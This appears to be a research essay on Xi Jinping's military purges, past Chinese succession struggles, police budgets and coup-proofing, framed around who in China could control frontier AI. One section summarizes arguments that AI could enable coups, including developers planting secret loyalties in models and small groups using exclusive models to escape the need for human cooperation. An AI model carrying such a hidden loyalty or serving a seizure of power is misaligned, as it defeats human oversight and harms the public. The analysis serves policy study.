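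Thomas Christensen, a China scholar at CSIS, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring because, he says, everyone near the top of the PLA has paid, taken or tolerated bribes. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took Zhang's slow progress toward the 2027 goals as a sign of disloyalty. These explanations may overlap, since a leader who expects obedience could see disloyalty as a political threat.

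The Fifth Plenum added another case that readiness doesn't explain well. Zhong Shaojun, one of the 16 officers, became Xi's secretary in Zhejiang province in 2002, followed him to Shanghai and Beijing, and moved into the military in 2013. Because he rose through Xi's private office, problems with missiles or training are unlikely to account for his fall. Readiness and ordinary graft probably explain most removals below the CMC, but politics looks like the stronger explanation at the very top and among the people closest to Xi.

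### The general who remains

Zhang Shengmin, 68, is the only officer left on the CMC alongside Xi. He trained in artillery before moving into political work. Boursorama's *Zhang Shengmin, le Monsieur propre de l'armée chinoise promu au Politburo* (2026) reports that he ran the CMC's discipline commission from 2017 to July 2026, so he oversaw the investigations that removed his colleagues. He became a vice chairman in October 2025. His promotion to the Politburo a year later was the first between party congresses since 1994. Steve Tsang, who directs the SOAS China Institute in London, told the news agency AFP that Zhang stands out more for political loyalty than for military professionalism.

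Xi gave Zhang Shengmin's job as head of the military's discipline commission to Zhang Shuguang on July 3, at a ceremony that also revealed a new Air Force commander, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). ABC News described Zhang Shengmin in October as deputy secretary of that commission. The Independent had earlier placed that post in the party-wide discipline body, which seems likelier. The Japan Times expects Zhang Shengmin to help vet candidates for the new high command.

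An army led this way could control frontier AI independently only if it had a general senior enough to protect an expensive program for years, secure chips and engineers for it, and keep the ministries out of it. No general is in that position now. Zhang owes his seat to Xi and has spent the past decade policing other officers. Anyone else who gained that much influence would look much like the men Xi has just removed. The Equipment Development Department, which is best placed to run such a program, has also suffered. One former head is in disgrace, and CSIS lists another of its directors as missing.

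But the purges also suggest that Xi doubts his control of the army. He chose most of these generals himself, after a first campaign that should have frightened them. Wuthnow concludes that Xi has not yet achieved "absolute leadership" over the army. The army still investigates itself, without civilian auditors or the Ministry of State Security. The purges have brought down the heads of the Political Work Department and the CMC's political and legal commission, as well as leaders of the military courts. Wuthnow calls the discipline commission the only oversight body the purge has not touched, though Lin and colleagues count two of its leaders among their confirmed or potential purge cases.

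Both readings can be true, because Xi can dismiss a general more easily than he can find out what the general is doing. Lin and colleagues trace corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force to the force's founding in 2015, but Xi did not remove its leaders until 2023. Even Zhong and Fang, whose trustworthiness is in doubt, had both directed the CMC's General Office, which manages what information reaches him. Officers who wanted to misuse an AI system would therefore find it easier to exaggerate its performance or run it outside its approved purpose than to seize control of it. Xi could dismiss them all, but he might do so years too late.

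For the next few years, the purges make it less likely that generals would hold frontier AI for their own ends. They are much weaker evidence of whether Xi would assign it to the army under his own supervision. John Culver of the Brookings Institution expects the purged force to be more politically reliable, which would give Xi a reason to trust it with the technology. But if Xi still distrusts his officers, he might also want software that makes him less dependent on their judgment.

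Xi could also put more civilians over the army, which Brian Hart of CSIS considers possible. The obvious step would be to name a civilian vice chairman of the CMC, but Hart would be surprised if Xi did that soon, because in the past it has amounted to naming the next leader.

The parts of the PLA with the most obvious uses for AI have lost fewer leaders than the rest of the PLA. As of February, the Cyberspace Force's leadership was intact. The Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force still had their commanders, although the latter's political commissar had probably been purged. Xi may trust these officers more, or they may have had less money to misuse and less time to misuse it, since all three arms date from 2024. These arms would give Xi experienced users of a new AI model even while the high command is in disarray.

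### Can the army still fight?

The best evidence that the purges did damage comes from exercises around Taiwan. In 2024, the PLA twice launched a large exercise within three or four days of an action by Taiwan that Beijing disliked. In April 2025, the month after the Eastern Theater's commander was detained, it took 19 days. Bonny Lin, who directs the China Power Project at CSIS, points out that Beijing classed the April event as a drill, which is simpler than an exercise, and announced its name only on the second day. In December, the PLA took 12 days to respond, but the exercise was larger and better organized. It came a week after Xi appointed a new theater commander on December 22.

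Lin accepts that politics could explain the delays, and two exercises a year are a small sample. But joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six was a complex exercise involving several services. The Joint Staff Department, which normally helps plan such exercises, had probably lost three of its deputy chiefs that year.

Despite the purges, the PLA's routine activity increased from 2024 to 2025 in the Taiwan Strait, in the South China Sea and near Japan. Suyash Desai, who studies the Chinese army's deployments opposite India, found that the number of exercises there had stayed steady for three or four years, even after six senior officials in the region were purged. He warns that their quality may have changed. Frightened commanders might stick to scripted routines, or closer inspection might make them train harder.

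Much of the dispute depends on which kind of war is being considered. Christensen thinks Xi's lack of faith in his generals makes an invasion of Taiwan less likely for a year or two but hardly affects the chance of a blockade, which is easier to carry out and to call off. Culver agrees that China has many ways to punish Taiwan without close coordination among its commands. Using AI to impose terms on the United States would require much more of the high command. If Fravel is right about how slowly officers can be promoted, for several years the PLA will be short of experienced people to run such an effort.

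Wuthnow expects the weakness to pass. Xi's reorganization of 2015 and 2016 also disrupted the army, which came out of it stronger. The next generals will be better educated and more comfortable with technology, and they will inherit large stocks of drones and precision missiles. Hart adds that Xi might favor younger officers who have worked directly with AI. A rebuilt leadership at the end of this decade could therefore want more from AI than the generals Xi removed, and be better at using it.

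### Advice from new generals

Such officers might also be less able to hold Xi back. Wuthnow describes them as a confident generation that grew up hearing that the United States was in decline. If Xi came to believe in an easy victory, as Vladimir Putin did before attacking Georgia and Ukraine, they would be less able to object than the men they replaced. Christensen also worries that if Zhang and his colleagues fell partly because they told Xi that the 2027 goals were unrealistic, their successors will have learned to report only good news. A decision-support system that relied on these officers' readiness reports would not correct the problem.

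This argument concerns whether China would start a war, and the purges may make Xi more cautious about that. He has learned that his army could hide serious faults from him for years, and he cannot know whether the inspectors found them all. In his February article, Wuthnow thought this uncertainty would weigh on any decision to order the PLA into combat. Xi may also give less weight to new assurances about the army because earlier ones were false.

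How long that caution lasts depends partly on whether Xi comes to believe the purge worked. The argument about lost restraint also assumes that the old generals restrained him. Some analysts think the circles around Zhang and He disagreed about how to prepare for a war over Taiwan, but no public record shows what Zhang advised or whether Xi listened.

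## The army in past leadership struggles

China's generals have never seized power from the party, but several times they have helped decide who led it. If command of troops usually decides these struggles, a general who backs the winner of the next one might expect a say over the country's AI laboratories. Six episodes between 1971 and 2004 partly support that idea but give more reason to doubt it.

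### Kingmakers or instruments

In one familiar account, politicians compete for power and the generals choose the winner. Many political scientists instead think that the army in a communist state simply carries out the decisions of the party's leading bodies. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) tests this second view by comparing two models of the power struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. It draws on party documents and memoirs that earlier historians lacked.

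| Question | "Economic" model | "Authority" model |
|---|---|---|
| Why do people back a contender? | He offers them better policies or patronage | He has prestige and personal ties, or damaging material on his rivals |
| Who chooses? | A defined group, in which the middle voter decides | Whichever body the winner manages to put in charge of the decision |
| Who enforces the result? | Soldiers and police, automatically | Soldiers and police, who have some freedom to pick which orders they obey |

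Torigian finds that the authority model fits better in both countries. The party's rules are ambiguous and it has no neutral arbiter, so contenders fight over the procedure as well as the leadership. The rules still have some force. Winners work hard to look lawful, losers almost never leave the party to fight it from outside, and soldiers do not overthrow a united civilian leadership. Shih's review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* summarizes the finding as saying that the leader with prestige and the ability to mobilize coercive agencies wins. On this account, the army plays a large role in the struggle but does not choose the winner.

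### Lin Biao, 1971

Lin Biao had more military offices on his side than any other loser in these struggles. He was defense minister and Mao Zedong's designated successor, and his allies ran the General Staff, the air force, military logistics and the navy's political work. Mao began to distrust him in 1970. He put his own people into the office that ran the Central Military Commission's daily business, replaced the leaders of the Beijing Military Region, and in the late summer of 1971 toured the south to turn regional commanders against Lin.

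Lin's son, an air force officer, planned a coup, though historians still dispute how much Lin knew about it. On September 13 the family fled, and their plane crashed in Mongolia. No unit fought for them. Mao and his premier, Zhou Enlai, then arrested Lin's senior allies and held them incommunicado. Lin held high military posts, but Mao had made sure most officers knew they would have to choose between the two men.

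### The Gang of Four, 1976

When Mao died on September 9, 1976, his widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen held a strong formal position. All four had risen during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against the party establishment. Zhang headed the PLA's General Political Department and was commissar of the Nanjing Military Region, but he had asked his daughter who would listen if he gave a talk at the department. Yao wrote in his diary that he had no iron in his hand, only a pen. To make up for their weak military support, the group built up a militia in Shanghai.

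The Gang of Four's opponents had better connections to the armed forces. Hua Guofeng was premier and first vice chairman of the party. Wang Dongxing commanded the guards who protected the leadership, and Marshal Ye Jianying was the informal head of the old generals. Of the 13 Politburo members in Beijing, four belonged to the Gang and at least six were in on the plan to remove them. Hua could probably have won a vote, but he did not call one because the Gang might have appealed to the full Central Committee. The plotters knew that Nikita Khrushchev had survived this way in 1957, when the Soviet defense minister, Georgy Zhukov, flew committee members to Moscow to overturn a vote against him. Torigian reports that Ye and the party elder Chen Yun counted the Central Committee's likely votes several times before they settled on force.

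Wang Dongxing's guards carried out the arrests on October 6 with the field army's backing. Ye had told the air force's commissar to leave the hospital and return to his post, and he told a deputy chief of staff to wait by the telephone and keep the services under control. Soldiers from the Beijing Garrison helped seize the central radio and television stations. In Shanghai some of the Gang's followers wanted to fight, but by October 13 the city's leaders had accepted that a militia could not resist the army.

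Torigian thinks histories that say the army decided the outcome overrate Ye by giving him most of the credit. Hua raised the idea of arrests first, and Ye himself told Hua that it would have been difficult to go ahead without Hua's approval as the party's senior vice chairman. But Torigian also doubts that Hua would have dared to act without Ye. The plot needed Hua's rank, Wang's guards and Ye's standing among the generals.

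### Deng against Hua, 1977 to 1981

After the arrests, Hua was chairman of the party, chairman of the CMC and premier. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, returned to work in July 1977 as a vice chairman and chief of the General Staff. He had been a political commissar in the wars against Japan and the Nationalists and had led the committee that directed one of the civil war's decisive campaigns. At the army's anniversary celebration that August, the crowd rose to applaud his portrait. The party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, which staff officers mocked.

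Torigian places the turning point in Hua's defeat in the spring of 1978, during quarrels over the military. He finds almost no difference between Hua's policies and Deng's, although the usual explanation is that Hua lost because he clung to Mao's policies while Deng wanted reform. In March, an explosion sank a destroyer and killed 134 people. Deng criticized the navy's commissar, who then met Hua, and Hua planned to inspect the fleet. According to an official party account, the commissar prepared 120 ships and 80 aircraft for the inspection without the General Staff's permission. Hua later denied that the commissar had come to complain. As CMC chairman, Hua had the authority to inspect the navy, but the inspection never took place.

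Deng then used the army in politics. In June 1978 the army's newspaper, the only leading publication that Wang Dongxing did not control, printed a long article supporting the slogan that practice is the only test of truth. The slogan was a rebuke to those who treated Mao's words as final, and one party intellectual recalled that people thought the gun had spoken. In 1979 Deng sent the army into Vietnam over the doubts of several senior commanders, which showed the rest of the leadership that it followed his orders. Torigian leaves open whether this was part of Deng's purpose.

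Deng's hold on the lower ranks was less secure. In November 1980, a temporary worker with a stolen gun walked into an artillery regiment near Tianjin, said he was an envoy of a new Central Committee, and claimed that people in the party wanted to overthrow Hua. All but one of the regimental and battalion officers he addressed declared their support for Hua. Deng called it a counterrevolutionary incident and pressed harder for a damning verdict on Hua, who had offered to resign that August and never tried to rally support. In June 1981, Deng took the CMC chair himself and let a protégé, Hu Yaobang, become party chairman.

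Hua's loss to Deng is the hardest of the six cases to reconcile with the chairman responsibility system. Hua held every title that system depends on, but Deng won without moving any units against him, because senior officers already regarded Deng as their commander.

### Tiananmen, 1989

By the spring of 1989, Deng's only remaining top post was CMC chair. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law against the protesters who had filled Tiananmen Square. Zhao was also the CMC's first vice chairman, but Torigian quotes a former chief editor of *People's Daily* as saying that neither Zhao nor his predecessor as general secretary could move a single unit.

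Many soldiers shared Zhao's doubts. Seven retired senior officers, including a former defense minister and a former chief of the General Staff, signed a letter asking that the army not enter the city. They wrote that the army belonged to the people and must not fire on them. The officers had great prestige but no longer commanded troops, and Deng sent the army in anyway.

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the PLA's best formations. A six-hour video of his court-martial appeared online on November 25, 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The organization's fuller text, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), makes it possible to reconstruct what he did.

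On the afternoon of May 18, the leaders of the Beijing Military Region told Xu to send 15,000 armed men and 200 to 300 armored vehicles into the capital by May 20. Xu had come from the hospital, where he had passed a kidney stone the day before. He asked what weapons the order covered, and objected after learning that they included heavy machine guns. He said this was a mass political movement that should be settled mainly by political means. If the leaders had to use force, he argued, the police should be enough, and any field troops should wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He warned that whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history," because in Beijing, unlike in battle, good and bad people, soldiers and civilians, would all be mixed together.

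Xu suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC meet to discuss the matter, and added that the legislature could discuss it too. Prosecutors accused him of also saying that such an order should come from the state and not the party, which Xu denied. The prosecutors' version amounts to rejecting the party's command of the army, while in Xu's version he only wanted the leadership to deliberate first. As a defendant, Xu had good reason to soften his words, and some of the witnesses worked for the people he had defied. Both sides agreed that he then telephoned the order to his political commissar, Wang Fuyi, said that he would not command the operation himself, and left the others to decide who would.

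The 38th Group Army entered Beijing without its commander, General Xu Qinxian, who had refused to lead the attack. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. The army sent Xu to prison for his refusal.

Xu's superiors wanted his consent. They argued with him, insisted that the order pass through him, and had colleagues try to change his mind that night. But they did not need his consent, because his commissar could receive the order and pass it on in his place. Stopping the operation would have taken refusals by many officers at once, and Xu never tried to organize any.

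### Deng's southern tour and Jiang's long goodbye

Deng handed the CMC chairmanship to Jiang Zemin in November 1989. In early 1992, Deng, aged 87 and without any office, toured southern China to revive market reforms that had stalled after Tiananmen. Yang Shangkun, a CMC vice chairman, traveled with him. Yang's half-brother, Yang Baibing, who ran the army's political department, announced that the PLA would "escort and protect" reform. Jiang soon endorsed Deng's line.

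This is the strongest evidence for the army as kingmaker in peacetime, since Deng was retired and got his way while generals publicly supported him. But provincial leaders who wanted growth also backed him, and nobody has shown that Jiang feared a coup more than Deng's reputation. At the party congress that October, Jiang kept his seat on the CMC while both Yangs lost theirs.

Jiang gave up the party leadership to Hu Jintao in November 2002 and the state presidency the following March, but remained chairman of the CMC until September 2004. For almost two years the party's leader did not command its army, and some officers complained of having two centers of authority. Jiang had never been a soldier and had no military reputation. His influence came from the title and from the generals he had promoted, so rank mattered more than in any earlier case. This was also the mildest of the six contests,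 and nobody knows whether the title would have protected him if Hu had tried to force him out.

### What the cases can prove

The men whose forces helped a leader win rarely kept their power. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov soon after Zhukov rescued him. Wang Dongxing, who arrested the Gang of Four, lost his place in the leadership in February 1980. Ye lost influence as Deng rose, and the Yangs fell within months of their service to Deng. A leader who has needed a general's help once knows that a rival could use the same help. A kingmaker who asked for control of AI developers would give the new leader another reason to remove him.

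Six cases are enough to disprove simple rules. Lin and Hua show that holding the highest military posts does not guarantee victory, and the arrests of 1976 show that soldiers and guards do more than formalize decisions the party has already made. But the cases cannot be used to estimate the odds in the next struggle. Deng won three of the six, so the results partly reflect his unusual standing. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Hua had watched how Mao and Zhou handled Lin's allies, and his circle studied the Soviet fight of 1957.

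The evidence is biased because the winners of these struggles write the party's official histories and the losers' families write memoirs to correct them. In New Books Network's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian admits that outsiders have not had a strong record of seeing into China's "black box". His account of Hua overturned what most scholars had believed for decades, and new documents could overturn his account too.

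### A crisis after Xi

Xi Jinping will be 74 at the 2027 party congress and has no apparent successor. The Spanish China scholar Xulio Ríos expects him to stay on unless something unforeseen happens, according to El Espectador's *Las sillas vacías en China*. The writer Deng Yuwen thinks a recognized heir is unlikely to emerge before the congress, according to Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*. Hindustan Times' *China's leadership is about to be shaken up* notes that no other civilian has joined Xi on the Central Military Commission (CMC), the step that marked him as the heir in 2010, two years before he took over.

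Xi has reasons to delay naming an heir. Naming one creates a rival center of power, but leaving the question open risks a split when he goes, according to Deccan Herald's *China Leadership*. If he died or became incapacitated without an heir, the party charter would leave the Central Committee to choose both the general secretary and the CMC's chairman. Before the next party congress, that would be the committee elected in 2022 and since thinned by purges, while afterward it would be one Xi had just selected. Torigian's cases suggest that the contenders would first try to settle the succession among a smaller group.

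Troop operations need the chairman's approval, so if the post fell vacant, no one could clearly give a lawful order to move troops until the party named a successor. Zhang Shengmin, the only officer left on the CMC, has a far smaller following among the generals than Ye had. But he has years of investigation files, and Torigian found that compromising material was one of the most effective weapons in past leadership struggles. What Zhang knows about other officers could matter more than any troops who might follow him.

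Ding Xuexiang heads the party's science commission and Cai Qi heads its internet commission, so both would start with more influence over AI. Ríos names Ding as someone to watch but does not call him the heir. Cai also heads the party's General Office, the job Wang Dongxing held in 1976, which has a formal tie to the leaders' bodyguards. If either man won, he would gain control of the AI developers through the offices that already direct them.

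A faction that controlled the army would probably gain control of the AI developers too, but through the party. Soldiers could surround a data center as quickly as the Beijing Garrison took the television stations, and they could copy any model they found there. But a laboratory would need willing researchers and the support of the civilian ministries to stay productive. Whoever became general secretary would control those ministries, and the winners of past struggles took the party's top posts, or gave them to protégés, before they remade everything below.

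A split in which one side had the troops and the other had the laboratories would probably not last. The closest precedent for the side without troops is the Gang of Four. They controlled the newspapers, the most powerful means of influence in Mao's China, and had a friendly militia in the largest industrial city, yet their followers gave up within a week. An AI model that could shut down the army's communications would give a faction much more leverage than newspapers, and might let it hold out long enough to bargain or to call the Central Committee meeting that Hua took care to avoid.

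### If machines replace the soldiers

The outcome of each of these struggles depended on people who could have refused to cooperate. Hua needed guards willing to arrest Mao's widow. Deng needed officers who would follow his orders over their chairman's, and in 1989 he needed commanders who would enter a crowded city with loaded weapons. *AI-enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation. Even dictators today need military personnel to use force and civil servants to govern. If AI systems surpassed the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense, a very small group might no longer need these people.

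They describe three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest models and use them to outplan and outfight everyone else. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

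As head of state, Xi is the obvious candidate to attempt an AI-enabled seizure of power in China, since he already has the legal authority and lacks only certainty that officers will obey. But replacing soldiers with machines would take much more than today's technology, and no army has yet replaced its infantry this way. During the years it would take, officers would have to help install the systems that made them dispensable, and some would realize what they were doing. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled Coups* argued that a plotter who drops his human helpers has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and can no longer easily use people to keep it in check.

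Some people would also still be able to refuse orders if the force were automated. Xu could decline to lead his men because the order had to pass through him. In an automated force, orders would pass through the engineers who train the models and set whose commands they accept. In China, most of those engineers now work for civilian companies. A ruler who used automation to free himself from his generals would therefore depend more on these engineers, and would have good reason to divide their work or watch them closely.

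Much would depend on whether the AI systems obeyed a person or an office. If they obeyed Xi personally, it would be unclear who commanded them after he died. The title of CMC chairman would become decisive in a way it has never been if the systems obeyed whoever held it. Hua Guofeng held it in 1978, and with such a force he could have inspected the navy whenever he chose, while Deng's reputation among the old generals would have given Deng little advantage.

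## The police and security services as rival holders of coercive AI

A Chinese leader who did not want to depend on the army's AI could turn to the police, the intelligence service or his own guards. The police hold records on nearly everyone in China, and spending on domestic security is more than four-fifths of the official defense budget. But the police ministry has had much less armed force to call on since 2018, when the CMC took sole command of the People's Armed Police (PAP). No public evidence shows any of these agencies directing a frontier AI developer.

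### Five organizations, two chains of command

| Body | Whom it answers to | Main coercive work |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | State Council; local bureaus also answer to local party leaders | Ordinary and political policing |
| Ministry of State Security | State Council | Counterintelligence, espionage and hacking |
| Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Party leadership | Oversight of police, state security, prosecutors and courts |
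| Central Guard Bureau | Party's General Office, though its guards are soldiers | Protection of top leaders |
| People's Armed Police | CMC | Riot control, guarding key sites, coast guard |

The political and legal commission has branches at every level of government. A city's police chief therefore takes orders from local party officials as well as from the ministry in Beijing, so the ministry controls its bureaus less tightly than the CMC controls its services. The Guard Bureau is tiny by comparison, but the arrest of the Gang of Four in 1976 showed that a few guards can settle a leadership struggle in one night.

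Until the end of 2017, the PAP answered to both the CMC and the State Council. The State Council lost its share of the command on January 1, 2018, under a decision announced in Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017). The defense ministry's spokesman said the change was mainly meant to strengthen centralized, unified leadership over the force, CGTN reported. Viola Zhou, in *Why China's armed police will now only take orders from Xi*, quoted observers who saw a more specific aim, to stop local authorities from using the PAP against the leaders in Beijing. Reports of the force's size differ widely, from 660,000 members in DW's *Chinese Communist Party controls paramilitary police* (2017) to 1.5 million in Zhou's article.

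In return, the Ministry of Public Security got the PAP's border defense units and some of its guard units. The PAP's firefighters and forestry units went to a new Ministry of Emergency Management. Xi left the military in command of the troops who can put down a riot and gave much of the rest to civilian ministries.

### What each side spends

Central government accounts make the army look far richer than the police. The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts central spending in 2025 at 1.785 trillion yuan for defense and 244 billion for public security. The central plan for 2026 is 1.910 trillion yuan for defense and 258 billion for public security, according to INP-WealthPK, a Pakistani news service. In both years, the defense figure is more than seven times the public security figure.

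The comparison is misleading because local governments pay for most policing but hardly any defense. China plans to spend 1.94 trillion yuan on defense at all levels in 2026, of which the central government will provide 1.91 trillion, according to CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026). CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* points out that the annual budget report has no detailed national breakdown, so readers who rely on it miss the local share. MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026) makes the same point about the latest report. However, the state newspaper China Youth Daily printed a national breakdown for 2025 alongside an article by Zhu (2025). It shows 1.545 trillion yuan for public security and 1.877 trillion for defense and diplomacy combined, of which diplomacy is a very small part.

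Both official totals leave out substantial spending. According to CSIS, leading unofficial estimates put real defense spending 30 to 40 percent above the published figure, and one study that adjusts for China's lower prices puts it at about twice the published figure. If the 2025 defense budget were 30 to 40 percent larger, the public security total would be roughly two-thirds of it. But the public security total omits the entire undisclosed budget of the Ministry of State Security, as well as spending on the party's political and legal commissions. It also omits the Ministry of Emergency Management, which spent 68.5 billion yuan in 2022 and has some responsibility for keeping order in a crisis.

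The CMC commands the PAP, but the PAP's budget still appears under public security. It was 145.5 billion yuan in 2022, about a tenth of the 1.44 trillion that China spent on domestic security that year, and including it overstates how much coercive power the civilians control. The PAP's budget also seems to have fallen by 40 percent, from 205.6 billion yuan in 2018 to 123.6 billion in 2019. Yet the same official table gives the 2019 figure as 118.7 percent of the previous year's, which cannot be right unless the finance ministry changed what it was counting. The transfer of PAP units to other ministries explains much of the apparent cut.

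After these corrections, the police still have a lot of money, but it is spread across thousands of local accounts. Provincial and local governments paid 86 percent of the domestic security bill in 2022, up from 83 percent ten years earlier. Many of them are short of revenue, and in 2025 prosecutors began a campaign against police who cross into other jurisdictions to extract fines and seize property. A ministry funded this way would struggle to pool enough for a frontier AI program, whereas nearly all of the army's official budget comes from one source. Xi has not favored the police in the overall budget either. Domestic security took 5.6 percent of government spending in 2012 and 5.5 percent in 2022.

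None of these accounts shows what the agencies spend on AI, and some give little information of any kind. The Xinjiang Public Security Department's *新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅2025年度部门决算公开说明* reports total income of about 1.58 billion yuan for 2025 but withholds the department's functions and structure.

### What the police run, and what they know

Police AI in China is mostly local. Researchers at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describe an "AI Police" unit that officials in Kunshan, a city in Jiangsu province, created in May 2023 to detect suspicious behavior, prevent crime and fight fraud. The unit has developed more than 220 AI models. With so many, they are probably narrow tools for particular tasks, and the count is little evidence of how well any of them works. The courts, which the political and legal commission also oversees, have used such software for longer. In 2006, a court in Shandong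 province introduced a sentencing program it had developed with a technology company.

By late 2025, the police were also exploring a newer technology, DeepSeek's large language models, for surveillance, data analysis and report writing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, which found the army using them too. Qiwen Lin (2025), in *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work*, presents the models as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service. Lin belongs to the police ministry's own university, so the paper is a good guide to police reformers' complaints but does little to show that DeepSeek fixes them.

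The police use AI that companies develop. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a police bureau with its own servers can keep running a model even if the company objects, but it still depends on the company for the next version. Much less is public about the Ministry of State Security, and the models it runs are secret. American prosecutors have charged its officers with hacking foreign companies and governments, so models that find software flaws would clearly be useful to it.

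The police's main advantage is their records. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局（本级）2025年度决算* lists the bureau's duties, which include managing household registration and identity cards and collecting information on anything that threatens stability. Together, such bureaus know who lives where, who is related to whom, and who has caused trouble before. The army keeps files on its own people and registers young men for conscription, but it has no known equivalent for the whole population. It has, however, asked suppliers for surveillance tools of its own. The police's records matter more than a slightly better model for an AI system meant to find people, but they matter far less for one meant to break into a foreign power grid.

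### Why a ruler divides his forces

Dictators have long worried that an army strong enough to defeat rebels or invaders is also strong enough to remove them. A ruler's measures against this danger are called coup-proofing. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia and found a common set of measures. The rulers relied on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and created several security agencies whose overlapping duties led them to watch one another. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded all these measures generously.

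The second force helps prevent coups because it has a separate chain of command. Ülgül and Demir, who study coups in Turkey, describe border guards, secret police and bodyguards as an "armed counterweight" to the army. A general who wants to seize the capital has to win over or defeat men who do not take his orders. To win them over, he must approach their commanders, any of whom might report him, and he may lose the surprise that most coups depend on.

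In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how this protection weakens an army in battle. Rulers who fear their officers tend to promote for loyalty, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage units from sharing information, all of which make complex operations harder. She argues that Iraq fought badly against Iran in the 1980s while Saddam Hussein followed these practices, and better after he relaxed them for part of the army late in the war.

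In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines under authoritarian rule and found a similar drawback in domestic security. She argued that a ruler has to choose whether to prepare for a coup or for popular unrest. Dividing the security agencies protects the ruler better against a coup, but the agencies then compete, hide information from each other and know less about the population. As a result, they tend to use more violence because they cannot tell opponents from bystanders.

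Scholars dispute how well coup-proofing works. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 to argue that it gives rulers time and ends runs of repeated coups, but leaves the underlying risk high. Quinlivan also counts military skill among the protective measures, which is hard to reconcile with Talmadge's account. China differs from all these countries because its officers belong to a ruling party with branches inside every unit, which gives Xi a way to watch them that Saudi princes did not have.

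### What the theory implies for AI

Suppose Xi obtained a model that finds software flaws far better than any other. The army's Cyberspace Force and the Ministry of State Security would both want it. If he followed the logic of coup-proofing, he would give each its own copy, on its own servers, with access to only part of the data. A small office under him would receive records of how each used the model. If officers then used their copy to attack the leadership's networks, they would face another agency with the same model. The police might get a version linked to population records and cut off from anything that controls weapons.

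AI would make this easier in one respect, because a ruler with spare chips can copy a trained model in hours, while raising a second army takes years. But training is the expensive part, so every agency might end up with a copy of the same developer's model. If an engineer had hidden a secret loyalty in that model, which is one of the dangers in the argument about AI-enabled coups, it would compromise all the agencies together. Dividing the users would then offer little protection, and a frightened ruler would want at least two developers as well. That would cost much more, though China already has several leading labs.

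Dividing AI systems between rival services would hurt China's performance in war, much as Talmadge describes. In a blockade of Taiwan, for example, commanders would want to combine the navy's and coast guard's sensor data into one picture of the sea, which would be harder if their systems were built not to share information. Two agencies with the same hacking model might also break into the same foreign network without telling each other, and the less careful one could alert the defenders to both.

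The police and the army are both known to use DeepSeek, which fits the expected pattern of separate agencies controlling the same model. This is weak support for the theory, though, because police forces and armies also keep separate systems in countries where leaders don't fear coups, both for secrecy and because they do different jobs. Stronger evidence would be two Chinese agencies running rival systems for the same task on the leader's orders, or one agency using AI to monitor another's officers.

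### The armed police as a test

The PAP's transfer seems to contradict the theory. Before 2018, China had a large paramilitary force that answered partly to civilians. A ruler afraid of his generals should have valued it as a counterweight, but Xi put it under the same commission as the army.

One explanation is that Xi feared other people more. Zhou Yongkang ran the political and legal commission from a seat on the Politburo Standing Committee until 2012. In 2015 a court jailed him for life for bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets. None of his successors at the commission has sat on the Standing Committee. After Xi took the PAP away from the State Council and local governments, nobody in Zhou's old position could call on it again.

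Another explanation is that the army and the People's Armed Police (PAP) still have separate chains of command below the Central Military Commission, at the level where coups happen. The PAP has its own headquarters and commanders, and an army general has no automatic right to command its troops. Xi may think he needs no civilian counterweight as long as both forces need his approval to move.

These explanations lead to different predictions about what Xi would do once he distrusted the generals. If he had moved the PAP mainly because he trusted the generals more than the police, the purges since 2023 should have led him to move it back or build up another force outside the CMC. He has not publicly done either. The officers expelled in October 2025 included Wang Chunning, who had commanded the PAP, so Xi seems to have distrusted its leaders too. His record therefore supports the explanation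 of concentration at the top with division below, and fits poorly with the simpler idea that he balances soldiers against policemen.

This suggests that Xi would worry less about which ministry runs an AI system than about whether he has final authority over its permissions. He could let the PAP and the army use the same model but give each separate controls. The arrangement would be fragile in a succession, because whoever became CMC chair would command both forces, and no civilian rival would have troops to match them.

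### Purges inside the police

Xi has also removed powerful officials from the civilian agencies. Ma Jian, a former vice minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018. In September 2022, courts gave suspended death sentences to Sun Lijun, a former vice minister of public security, and Fu Zhenghua, who had held the same post before becoming justice minister. Party investigators accused Sun of building a clique and having inflated political ambitions. The courts convicted both men of taking bribes, so graft may explain much of their fall, as it may for many of the generals. But the clique-building accusation against Sun makes it hard to believe that Xi would trust the police with technology he would not trust to the army.

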